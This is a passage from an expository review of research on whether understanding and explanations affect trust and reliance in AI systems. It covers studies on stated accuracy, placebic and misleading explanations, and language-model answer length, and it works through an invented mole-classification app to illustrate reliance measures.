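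Tim Schrills and Thomas Franke's Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale measures understanding only from the user's side. Users rate how well a system lets them see what information it uses, understand how it processes that information and predict what it will do. These self-ratings have the same weakness as Rehman's. But the scale has no items about trust, so researchers can use it alongside a trust scale and see whether scores on the two change together.

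Reporting the measures separately also lets readers judge the dispute for themselves. Readers who think understanding is part of trust can add the separate scores together and see what difference it makes, but those who disagree cannot recover the separate scores from a published total. Readers have the separate scores for the egg cooker only because Chakraborty and colleagues printed all six.

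## Whether people must understand performance before they can judge it

Questionnaires can measure how accurate users think a system is, but not whether they are right. For example, Rehman's respondents rated accuracy separately from understanding, and may have misjudged both. This matters because, according to Visser and colleagues, some researchers define appropriate trust as a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. If nobody could judge performance without understanding the system, trust could not be based on performance alone.

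Users might need to know three things before they can judge performance. The first is what counts as a correct output. For the mole app, a label is correct if it agrees with the biopsy result. The second is what a performance figure such as "90 per cent accurate" means. The third is how the system works, for instance that the app's network responds to uneven borders. These are separate requirements, since a user could know the first two things without knowing the third.

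On reliabilist accounts such as Durán and Formanek's, somebody must know which outputs are correct, because nobody can measure reliability otherwise. Users, or experts acting for them, must also understand the resulting figures, but users do not need to know how the system works. Jacovi and colleagues require that knowledge only for intrinsic trust.

Madsen and Gregor's scale does not depend on any of these claims, because understanding could be part of trust even if it did not help people judge performance. If people did need to know how a system works before they could judge its performance, understanding would be a precondition for that judgement rather than a part of trust.

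### From performance to process and back

Lee and See argue that people draw inferences among performance, process and purpose. An operator can infer how a machine works by watching what it does, or use knowledge of how it works to estimate how well it will perform.

Some of the experiments Lee and See review fit this account. Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant rated their trust in its performance, process and purpose separately. A fault in the plant affected the process ratings most, so operators apparently took it as a sign of how the system worked. Other experiments found that a small fault with unpredictable results could lower trust more than a large but constant error, which makes sense because an operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers a tenth too little. They conclude that appropriate trust depends on understanding how circumstances affect what the automation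 can do, which is less demanding than understanding its algorithm.

The mole app shows why a record of performance may not be enough. Suppose a user photographs 20 moles that a dermatologist has already diagnosed, and the app labels 16 correctly. The observed accuracy is 80 per cent, but another 20 photographs might give a different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples. The Wilson method calculates it as

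(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed proportion (0.8), *n* is the number of photographs (20) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is about 58 to 92 per cent, so the app could be excellent or only a little better than a coin toss. With 160 correct labels out of 200, the interval would be 74 to 85 per cent.

The user knows even less about how well the app detects melanomas. If three of the 20 moles were melanomas and the app caught two of them, the interval for the share it catches is 21 to 94 per cent.

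Knowledge of the process could help here. Suppose the user took 14 of the photographs in daylight and six under a yellow lamp, and the app was right about all 14 of the first group but only two of the second. A user who knows that the app compares colours with a library of daylight photographs has a reason to count the two groups separately instead of using the overall figure of 80 per cent, which describes neither group. The interval is then 78 to 100 per cent for daylight and 10 to 70 per cent for lamplight.

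A user who knew nothing about the library might also notice this pattern, but people who search a small sample for patterns often find meaningless ones. Suppose the user divides the 20 photographs into two groups of ten in ten unrelated ways, such as by left or right side of the body. Even if none of these divisions is related to accuracy, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one puts all four mistakes in the same group. A user who understands the process has a better idea of which division to check.

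Beliefs about the process can also mislead. If the makers have since corrected the app for lamplight, a user who remembers the old weakness will ignore good labels. If the network responds to shadows but the user thinks it responds to borders, the user may accept a wrong label on a mole with an obviously uneven border. Even a user who correctly believes that the app compares colours has to count results to find out whether lamplight lowers its accuracy to 85 per cent or 35.

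Inferring process from performance is also risky. Mistakes under a lamp could come from the colour of the light or from blur, since phone cameras need longer exposures in dim light. A user who blames the colour may buy a whiter lamp and keep taking blurred photographs.

Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may be the better choice if users can understand it. Suppose one photo-labelling app is right 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes follow no pattern that users can recognise. Another is right 85 per cent of the time and fails only on dim photographs. Users who know this can retake them and end up with almost no wrong labels.

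### Knowing which outputs are correct

In the example with 20 moles, a dermatologist had supplied the right answers. In ordinary use, people learn only some of the right answers, and these can mislead them about how accurate the app is. Suppose a clinic uses the app on 100 moles. The app labels ten suspicious, and biopsies show that two of them are melanomas. It labels the other 90 harmless and is wrong about one, but nobody discovers the mistake for years. The app was right 91 times out of 100, but the clinic checked only ten labels and found eight of them wrong.

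*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) examines how people judge a model when they are not told the right answers. Online workers predicted whether someone on a speed date had wanted to see the other person again. For each date, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. On the first 20 of the 30 dates, people in a pilot study had mostly agreed and felt confident, though they were sometimes wrong. The model agreed with the pilot study's majority on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these dates, depending on the participant's group.

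Participants never learned whether the model was right. How much they relied on it for the last ten dates depended on how often it had agreed with them earlier. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 dates how often the model had been right, which was either 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Participants' reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and earlier agreement no longer affected it.

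People who are good at a task can judge a model well by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy *a*, a model answers them with accuracy *m*, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on a share *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*) of the questions. A dermatologist who judges 90 per cent of moles correctly will agree with an 80 per cent accurate app 74 per cent of the time, and with a 60 per cent accurate app 58 per cent of the time. A layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with the two apps 56 and 52 per cent of the time, a difference too small to notice. Someone who guesses at random will agree with any app about half the time.

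Shared mistakes make agreement even less informative. An app that repeated all of the hiker's judgements would always agree with the hiker but be only 60 per cent accurate. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them. The same problem arises with language models. People can check a model's answers on subjects they know, but on other subjects they may have to go by whether an answer sounds right, or by superficial features such as the length of its explanation.

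People without expertise may also fail to notice mistakes. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes research in which non-experts often accepted wrong labels as valid, so the systems seemed more accurate than they were.

Even people who recognise a system's mistakes may judge it badly. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image-detection system's output trusted it less than those who gave no corrections. The researchers detected no effect on trust from whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Perhaps correcting mistakes made participants remember them better.

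Users who judge a system from their own experience need to know which outputs are correct. Those who rely on a published test can leave that to the testers, but they should still find out what the testers counted as correct. An app that matches one dermatologist's opinion on 95 per cent of photographs may match biopsy results less often.

### What people make of an accuracy figure

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, also used speed dates, but they told some participants how accurate the model had been. In the main experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. Some read that the model had been correct for 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of people in a large earlier data set, while others received no figure. The researchers had built a model for each of these accuracies, and all the models made the same predictions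 for the 40 dates. After 20 dates, participants saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

Before this feedback, people followed models with a stated accuracy of 90 or 95 per cent more often than other models. Stated accuracy explained 6.1 per cent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it. After the feedback, it explained only 1.4 per cent.

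This is a larger change than 20 results justify. The researchers had calculated the stated figures from 500 cases. If the new cases are like the old ones, the best estimate is (450 + 16) / 520, or 89.6 per cent, for the 90 per cent model and 60.8 per cent for the 60 per cent model. The difference between the models should therefore have mattered almost as much after the feedback as before. But the participants did not know how many earlier cases there were, and new cases can differ from old ones. Yin and colleagues think that giving weight to personal experience is probably desirable when it differs substantially from the stated accuracy, but they warn that a few early mistakes could make people distrust an accurate model.

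The mole app's makers should take this warning seriously. If the app is 90 per cent accurate, about eight in 100 users will see it make at least two mistakes on their first five photographs. Lee and See report that low initial reliability lowers trust even after a system improves. Users who delete the app will not see its later successes.

Participants did interpret the feedback sensibly in one respect. Even those who had read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored 80 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 68 of the 1,994 participants. When someone is deciding whether to follow a model, comparing its accuracy with their own is more useful than comparing it with the advertised figure.

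Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. When the model got only 11 of the first 20 dates right, its stated accuracy, 60 or 90 per cent, no longer made a detectable difference. This was reasonable, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would hardly ever do so badly. In the last experiment, 1,042 people saw a model get 55, 80 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates right, then identical predictions for the rest. Observed accuracy affected how often they followed the model both when its stated accuracy was 50 per cent and when it was 90 per cent.

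People who rely on an accuracy figure need to understand it, because otherwise even a worthless score can increase their trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports a study in which people used a model's predictions to detect deception. Participants trusted the predictions more when told the model was 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, than when given no figure. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the figure as a frequency.

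Understanding a system's stated accuracy is not enough to use the system well. A user can understand that the mole app is right nine times out of ten without knowing which of its labels are wrong. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand, but that this did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or their results with it.

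Other studies have found that people rely on automated aids both too much and too little. The Psychonomic Society article *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer detection task in which people did worse when they knew the AI's accuracy, because they relied on it too much. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people used a diagnostic aid less efficiently as it became more useful. The paper attributes such losses to people's tendency to use aids too little.

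### Whether users need to know how the system works

In the speed-dating experiments, people adjusted their reliance on the model based on its accuracy, without any explanation of how it worked. But the researchers had calculated the accuracy for them. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants had to estimate the model's accuracy themselves.

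Sixty students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs that a simulated system had labelled. For some students, 38 of the labels were right, and for others 28. Some saw no explanations, while others saw explanations in the form of red boxes, either on features such as eyes and ears or on the background and vague patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the system would be right about each of 50 new photographs, and afterwards estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

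Students who saw no explanations estimated the systems' performance fairly well, although they tended to rate the weaker system too high and the stronger one too low. They could tell a cat from a dog themselves and did not need to know how the system did it. Explanations that put boxes on eyes and ears did not raise the estimates, but boxes on the background lowered them, whichever system the students saw.

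Nourani and colleagues regard these low estimates as errors because the students had seen more correct labels than their estimates implied. But a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them will probably fail on a dog indoors. The students may have sensibly used what they had learned about the process to predict performance on new photographs. The experiment cannot show whether they were right, because the system was simulated and never labelled the new photographs. Each combination of accuracy and explanation also had only about ten students.

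In a study by Nourani and colleagues, students who had only a system's record judged its accuracy well, and sensible explanations did not change their estimates. These results do not support the paper's general conclusion that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its record alone.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) directly compared the effects of accuracy and explanations. They analysed responses from 286 people who had sorted 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then sorted them again with a program's help. The program was 97, 76 or 3 per cent accurate. Some participants saw each tweet with the four words that had most influenced the program highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. The table shows their average ratings out of 5.

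| Program's accuracy | Trust: no words / influential words / random words | Self-rated understanding: no words / influential words / random words |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 / 2.7 / 2.7 | 4.1 / 3.9 / 3.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 / 2.6 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 3.8 / 2.9 |
| 3% | 2.0 / 1.9 / 2.0 | 2.9 / 2.5 / 2.5 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the highlighted words did, and neither kind of highlighting raised trust. The trust score was the average of all 19 statements in Körber's questionnaire, including four on understandability. Those four are too few to account for most of the gap in trust between the best and worst programs.

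The least accurate program always gave the opposite label to the most accurate one, so both were equally predictable. Anyone who noticed could have reversed its labels and been right 97 per cent of the time. Yet people who saw no highlighted words rated its predictability at 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the most accurate one, and felt that they understood it less. They seem to have inferred from its poor performance that it was hard to understand. Lee and See describe this inference from performance to process, but here it led people to the wrong conclusion.

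Papenmeier and colleagues also observed how often participants switched from a correct answer to the program's wrong one. With the most accurate program, participants who saw the influential words highlighted did so in 36 per cent of the cases where they could have. Those who saw no highlighted words did so in 6 per cent, although they reported more trust. Each participant had only about one such opportunity, so these figures are very uncertain.

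These experiments show that people can judge how well a system has performed without knowing how it works, if they can recognise correct outputs or have a performance figure they understand. Knowing how the system works is more useful for predicting what it will do in new conditions.

An explanation can also make people trust a system too much. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Participants looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

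Users can know why an aid makes mistakes without knowing how often it makes them. Suppose one aid mistakes shadows for soldiers on 5 per cent of slides and another does so on 40 per cent. The same explanation applies to both, and it may make each mistake seem excusable. To choose between the aids, users would need to know how often each one is wrong, or learn to recognise the shadows that cause its mistakes.

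## Whether understandable explanations raise trust

Participants in Dzindolet and colleagues' research trusted an automated aid more once they knew why it might err. This added trust can be good or bad, depending on the aid. Researchers have run many studies on whether explanations usually raise trust, and reviewers have since combined the results.

### What 90 studies add up to

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They found 1,305 records and kept the 90 studies that reported suitable statistics. They pooled these in a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from study to study. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218.

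A correlation of that size accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. If half the users in an experiment saw explanations, their average trust would be 0.4 standard deviations higher than that of the other half. A randomly chosen user with explanations would then trust the system more than a randomly chosen user without them about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, and weak fits better on the scale they cite.

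The confidence interval is narrow because it describes only the average correlation. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78 per cent of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that the true correlation in a new study would probably lie between about 0.01 and 0.37. The effect of explanations on trust might therefore range from almost nothing to quite a lot, depending on the setting.

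Atf and Lewis do not test which features of a study, known as moderators, account for these differences. They count the studies by type, including 25 that used models people can understand directly and 30 that used post-hoc methods such as LIME, but they don't compare the correlations between types. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether people trust Rudin's interpretable models more than explanations of black boxes.

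Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but a correlation cannot establish this. Their criteria did not require researchers to assign explanations at random. In surveys like Rehman's, people may rate a system as explainable because they already trust it, or they may rate both explainability and trust highly because the system works well. Atf and Lewis also say they focus on trust as confidence and predictability, so some of the trust measures may overlap with understanding and inflate the correlation. Of the 90 studies, 30 relied on interviews, observation or similar methods, which do not readily yield a correlation.

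### What clinicians report

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed studies that measured practising clinicians' trust in AI with explanations. Of 778 articles published by March 2023, ten qualified. Explanations raised trust in five studies. In two others, they could raise or lower it, depending on the explanation. Two studies found no effect, and one was inconclusive.

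The five positive studies are weaker evidence than this count suggests. In the largest, among 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results explainable were more inclined to trust it, but this is again only a correlation. Another asked pathologists whether the explanations had increased their trust, and 70 per cent agreed, but such a question encourages people to agree out of politeness. A third study had ten participants, and a fourth did not clearly report its number of participants. By contrast, an experiment in which 223 doctors saw X-rays with and without annotations found that the annotations had little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

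In one of the two mixed studies, Naiseh and colleagues showed 41 medical practitioners four kinds of explanation from an AI tool for chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants found it easier to understand the explanations that cited similar cases and those that described what would have changed the advice. Yet they did not consider the tool more competent when it gave these explanations.

### Trust during a drive

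Two experiments in a driving simulator measured trust repeatedly, because a single rating cannot show how trust changes as people use a system. In one, 31 people played Tetris while a simulated self-driving car took them along a motorway. They rated their trust on a shortened Jian scale from 1 to 7 before the main drive and after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres.

Average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 among the 15 people whose car worked without a fault. For the other 16, the car malfunctioned halfway through and stopped safely at the roadside. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre, and reached 6.0 by the seventh. At that point, trust did not differ detectably between the two groups.

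This recovery was quicker than some theories predict. Lucas and colleagues argue that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, and that after an error it can regain their trust by performing well, but not their blind trust. The drivers may have had little blind trust to lose, since they rated their trust at only 4.6 before trying the car. The malfunction also did them no harm.

The other experiment, with 47 people, tested whether prior information could prevent the fall. About half the drivers learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the car's sensors, and that the car would then stop safely. They also experienced such a malfunction in a practice drive. The rest learned only that the car had a safe mode.

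When the car malfunctioned in the main drive, trust fell by 0.47 points among the 11 drivers without the information and by 0.08 points among the 12 who had it. By the end, the two groups' ratings were almost the same, at 5.96 and 5.90. The information also made no detectable difference before the main drive, though it might have been expected to put people off. It therefore had very little effect on initial learned trust, and its effect appeared only in dynamic learned trust, when the car malfunctioned.

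The informed drivers might have stayed calm because of the practice malfunction rather than the explanation. However, drivers in the 31-person experiment also practised with a malfunction, without learning its cause, and their trust still fell by 0.6 points. This suggests that the explanation contributed, although comparing separate experiments is risky. The groups were also very small, and the researchers tested each group's fall in trust separately instead of comparing the two falls directly.

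### When more information lowers trust

An explanation may matter most to people who have just had an unpleasant surprise. Kizilcec studied this in *How Much Information?* (2016) with 103 people on an online course. They had graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or inaccurate graders. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw all of this plus the original grades their peers had given them and how the algorithm had changed those grades. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

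| Learner's grade | Grade only | With explanation | With explanation and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

The explanation seems to have restored trust among disappointed learners, but the original grades seem to have destroyed it again. Among the other learners, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The amount of information had no detectable average effect across all learners, so a reviewer who recorded only the overall result would have missed this pattern.

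Kizilcec suggests that the original grades might have lowered trust either by confusing people or by drawing their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the disappointing result. A learner who sees that one classmate gave a much higher grade than the others has a new reason to be upset.

Like the egg cooker's total score, the trust measure included understanding. One of the four ratings it averaged was how well learners understood how their grade was computed. Learners reported less understanding when they saw the original grades, but this cannot explain most of the fall in the average from 3.72 to 2.77. That rating would have had to drop by 3.8 points to lower the average by 0.95 on its own, which is hardly plausible on a five-point scale.

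Understanding may not have produced the rise in trust. The explanation included the phrase "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have understood. Learners were also told that the procedure corrected for harsh graders, which a disappointed learner would want to hear. Kizilcec suggests that presenting the procedure as fair may have been necessary for the effect.

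*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) measured surprise directly in an experiment where 218 people assessed six job applicants with help from an algorithm. The algorithm scored three applicants accurately and the other three 40 per cent too low. The low scores raised participants' surprise by 0.62 points on a five-point scale, and each extra point of surprise went with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives a drop in trust of 0.45 points, which accounts for the whole 0.44-point difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate scores. But participants rated surprise and trust at the same time, so distrust may have made some scores seem more surprising.

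Half the participants also saw bar charts of how each qualification had affected the score. They rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for the rest. When the scores were too low, the charts were wrong in the same direction, which participants could have noticed by comparing them with the applicant's CV. Yet those who saw the charts were no more surprised by the wrong scores, and they stayed closer to them. Many apparently did not use the charts to check the algorithm.

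Explanations can also affect users in opposite ways. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found that transparency made an emotion-detection system seem more accurate to some participants and less accurate to others. An average effect near zero can therefore hide real effects on individual users.

### Explanations that contain no information

If explanations raise trust by helping people understand a system, an explanation with no information should have no effect. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an older experiment at a library photocopier, where 60 per cent of people let a stranger with a small job go first when the stranger gave no reason. When the stranger added "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed, almost as many as when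 the stranger claimed to be in a rush.

Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan a diet for their mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The table shows how many people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with two statements, and how many chose the salad the app recommended for lunch even though the mother disliked salad.

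| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after seeing empty explanations than after seeing real ones. With ten people in each group, that difference means little, but the gap between either group and the people without explanations is striking. Real explanations may still have had some advantage, because six people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who saw empty ones.

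However, one of the empty explanations promised users the best result if they chose the recommended meal, on the grounds that the algorithm had calculated it. Although that reason is worthless, the promise could still influence users, and people without explanations never saw it. All four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them, rather than the presence of an explanation. Eiband and colleagues propose that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. This is a good idea, provided that the empty ones make no promises.

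Other experiments show that bad explanations can also reduce reliance on a system or harm people's opinion of it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs were winners. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. The students in Nourani and colleagues' experiment thought less of a system whose red boxes marked the background instead of the animal. Most people have opinions about songs and can recognize a cat's ears, so they were better able to judge whether the explanations made sense than the nutrition app's users were.

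### Misleading explanations of a bail model

A detailed explanation can also mislead people. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates.

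They also explained the model with sets of short rules. One set left out race and gender, and another also added jail terms and missed court dates. Both sets gave the same prediction as the model in more than 97 per cent of test cases. This is possible because facts about people are correlated. If everyone in one postcode belonged to one race and everyone in the next postcode to another, a rule about postcodes would always give the same predictions as a rule about race.

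In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9 per cent of those who saw the model itself said yes. Of those who saw rules that left out race and gender, 70 per cent said yes, as did 88 per cent of those who saw rules that left out race and gender and included the facts the students wanted. When the explanation included those facts but also race and gender, only 10 per cent said yes. Each group had only about ten people, but a gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance.

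The explanation that mentioned race did not raise trust, so the students were not simply reacting to seeing an explanation. They read the rules, understood them and drew a sensible conclusion, and most gave the presence or absence of race and gender as their reason. But they wrongly assumed that the rules described how the model worked. In this case, an understandable explanation raised trust by giving people a false belief about the system, and an accurate view of the system lowered it.

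### Longer answers from language models

Language models can write an explanation of any length for any answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how such explanations affect people's confidence in the answers. The 301 participants saw questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. These estimates measure the perceived trustworthiness of each answer, rather than trust in the model as a whole.

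In one set of experiments, researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure the model sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. Some answers came with no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with no reasons.

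Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the probability that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities scored much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

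Participants had little chance of checking the reasons. Many questions required specialist knowledge, and when people rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own choice was right 33 per cent of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39 per cent of the time. They did respond to how sure the model sounded. People who could not judge the content therefore seem to have treated length as another sign of quality.

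### Three routes from explanation to trust

These experiments suggest three ways an explanation can affect trust. One is real understanding, where users learn something true about a system and adjust their trust accordingly. The law students who saw the bail model itself did this, and few of them trusted it. The drivers who knew why their car might stop probably did too. Designers cannot count on real understanding to raise trust, because a true explanation of a bad system should lower it.

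A feeling of understanding can raise trust even if the user has learned nothing. The eight people who felt they understood the nutrition app after reading empty explanations are one example. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants are another, since they reported more understanding but did not find the wrong scores more surprising.

Users may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, assuming that only a capable system or a careful company could explain its results. They can do this without reading the explanation or feeling that they understand anything. The long answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments may have worked this way, but they may also have made people feel that they understood. The researchers did not ask about understanding, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

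Researchers could separate all three routes, because each predicts a different pattern of trust. They could use the two versions of the mole app, which score equally well on a hospital's photographs although one responds to uneven borders and the other to ink marks. Every user would see the same labels. Some would get no explanation, some an empty sentence with no reassurance, and some a faithful explanation of the same length. Users would then rate their trust on a scale with no statements about understanding, rate their own understanding, and predict the app's labels for new photographs.

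| Comparison | Real understanding | Feeling of understanding | Mere presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sentence, compared with no explanation | No change | Rises if users feel they understand more | Rises |
| Faithful explanation of the border app, compared with the empty sentence | Rises | Rises if users feel they understand more | No change |
| Faithful explanation of the ink app, compared with the empty sentence | Falls | Rises if users feel they understand more | No change |

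If the empty sentence raised both trust and self-rated understanding, the increase in trust could have come from the feeling of understanding or from the presence of a sentence. To separate these causes, the researchers could ask half the users in every group to write down how the app reaches its labels before they rate their trust. Many would find that they could not, so their self-rated understanding should fall while the explanation stayed on the screen. If their trust fell too, the feeling of understanding was probably supporting it. Including users who saw no explanation would show whether the writing task itself makes people suspicious.

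Such an experiment would need to be much larger than most of those described here. Researchers need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which corresponds to Atf and Lewis's average correlation. The difference between an empty explanation and a real one may well be smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people in each group.

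## Whether understandable explanations make trust fit the system

Even a large experiment of this kind would show only why explanations change trust, not whether the change is for the better. Many researchers therefore ask whether explanations calibrate trust, that is, bring it into line with what the system can do. Others think the better test is what users do with the system's output. In most research on both questions, users have to understand an explanation, though in one series of experiments they had to understand the system itself.

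### The case for judging behaviour

On the behavioural view, researchers should test whether people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, whatever they say about trust or understanding. The main reason is that harm comes from what people do. A user who tells a researcher she distrusts the app, but skips the dermatologist because it said "harmless", is in as much danger as a user who trusts it completely.

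Behaviour is also easier to compare with the system's performance than a trust rating is, because anyone with the biopsy results can count how many right and wrong labels a user accepted.

Ratings of trust may also be less precise than they look. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate their trust in each of 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, as well as the assessment's trustworthiness and probable accuracy. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so most people seem to have answered the three questions in the same way. Better wording might separate the answers, but measuring behaviour avoids the problem.

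What people say about a system can also differ from what they do with it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A researcher who had measured only confidence would have concluded that the information worked.

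Finally, the behavioural test works whether or not trust is defined to include understanding. An explanation that helps people reject wrong labels and accept right ones is useful under either definition.

### How to measure reliance

The simplest measures count how often people go along with a system. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) uses two. Agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. Switch percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer. Suppose a user and the mole app initially agree on 70 of 100 photographs, and the user switches to the app's answer on 12 of the other 30. The agreement percentage is 82, but the switch percentage is 40. Zhang and colleagues consider switching the stricter measure, because a user who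 ignored the app would still agree with it 70 times.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the system's. Someone who values a flat at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

These measures show how much people rely on a system, but not whether they do so at the right times. To measure that, researchers have to know which outputs were correct. They can then subtract the share of wrong outputs that users accept from the share of right outputs they accept. The result is a simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. If users also answer before they see the AI's output, researchers can separate two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance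 means keeping a wrong answer when the AI's was correct.

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person and an AI work together. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that joint accuracy should be higher than the accuracy of either one alone, which they call complementary performance. Otherwise, one of them working alone would be at least as accurate.

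### One hundred photographs

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. The mole app labels 100 photographs, 80 of them correctly. Users either accept a label or decide for themselves, in which case they are right half the time. One group sees no explanations, a second sees persuasive explanations that make every label sound plausible, and a third sees explanations it can check, such as a patch that shows when the app has mistaken a hair for part of the mole.

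| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Checkable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 80 | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) | 6 (30%) |
| All labels accepted, out of 100 | 76 | 94 | 82 |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 5 points | 65 points |
| Correct decisions after setting a label aside | 12 of 24 | 3 of 6 | 9 of 18 |
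| Joint accuracy | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Persuasive explanations rank first if a researcher measures only how many labels people accept. They rank last on discrimination, because people who see them accept nearly every label, and in the middle on joint accuracy. Checkable explanations rank first on both discrimination and joint accuracy.

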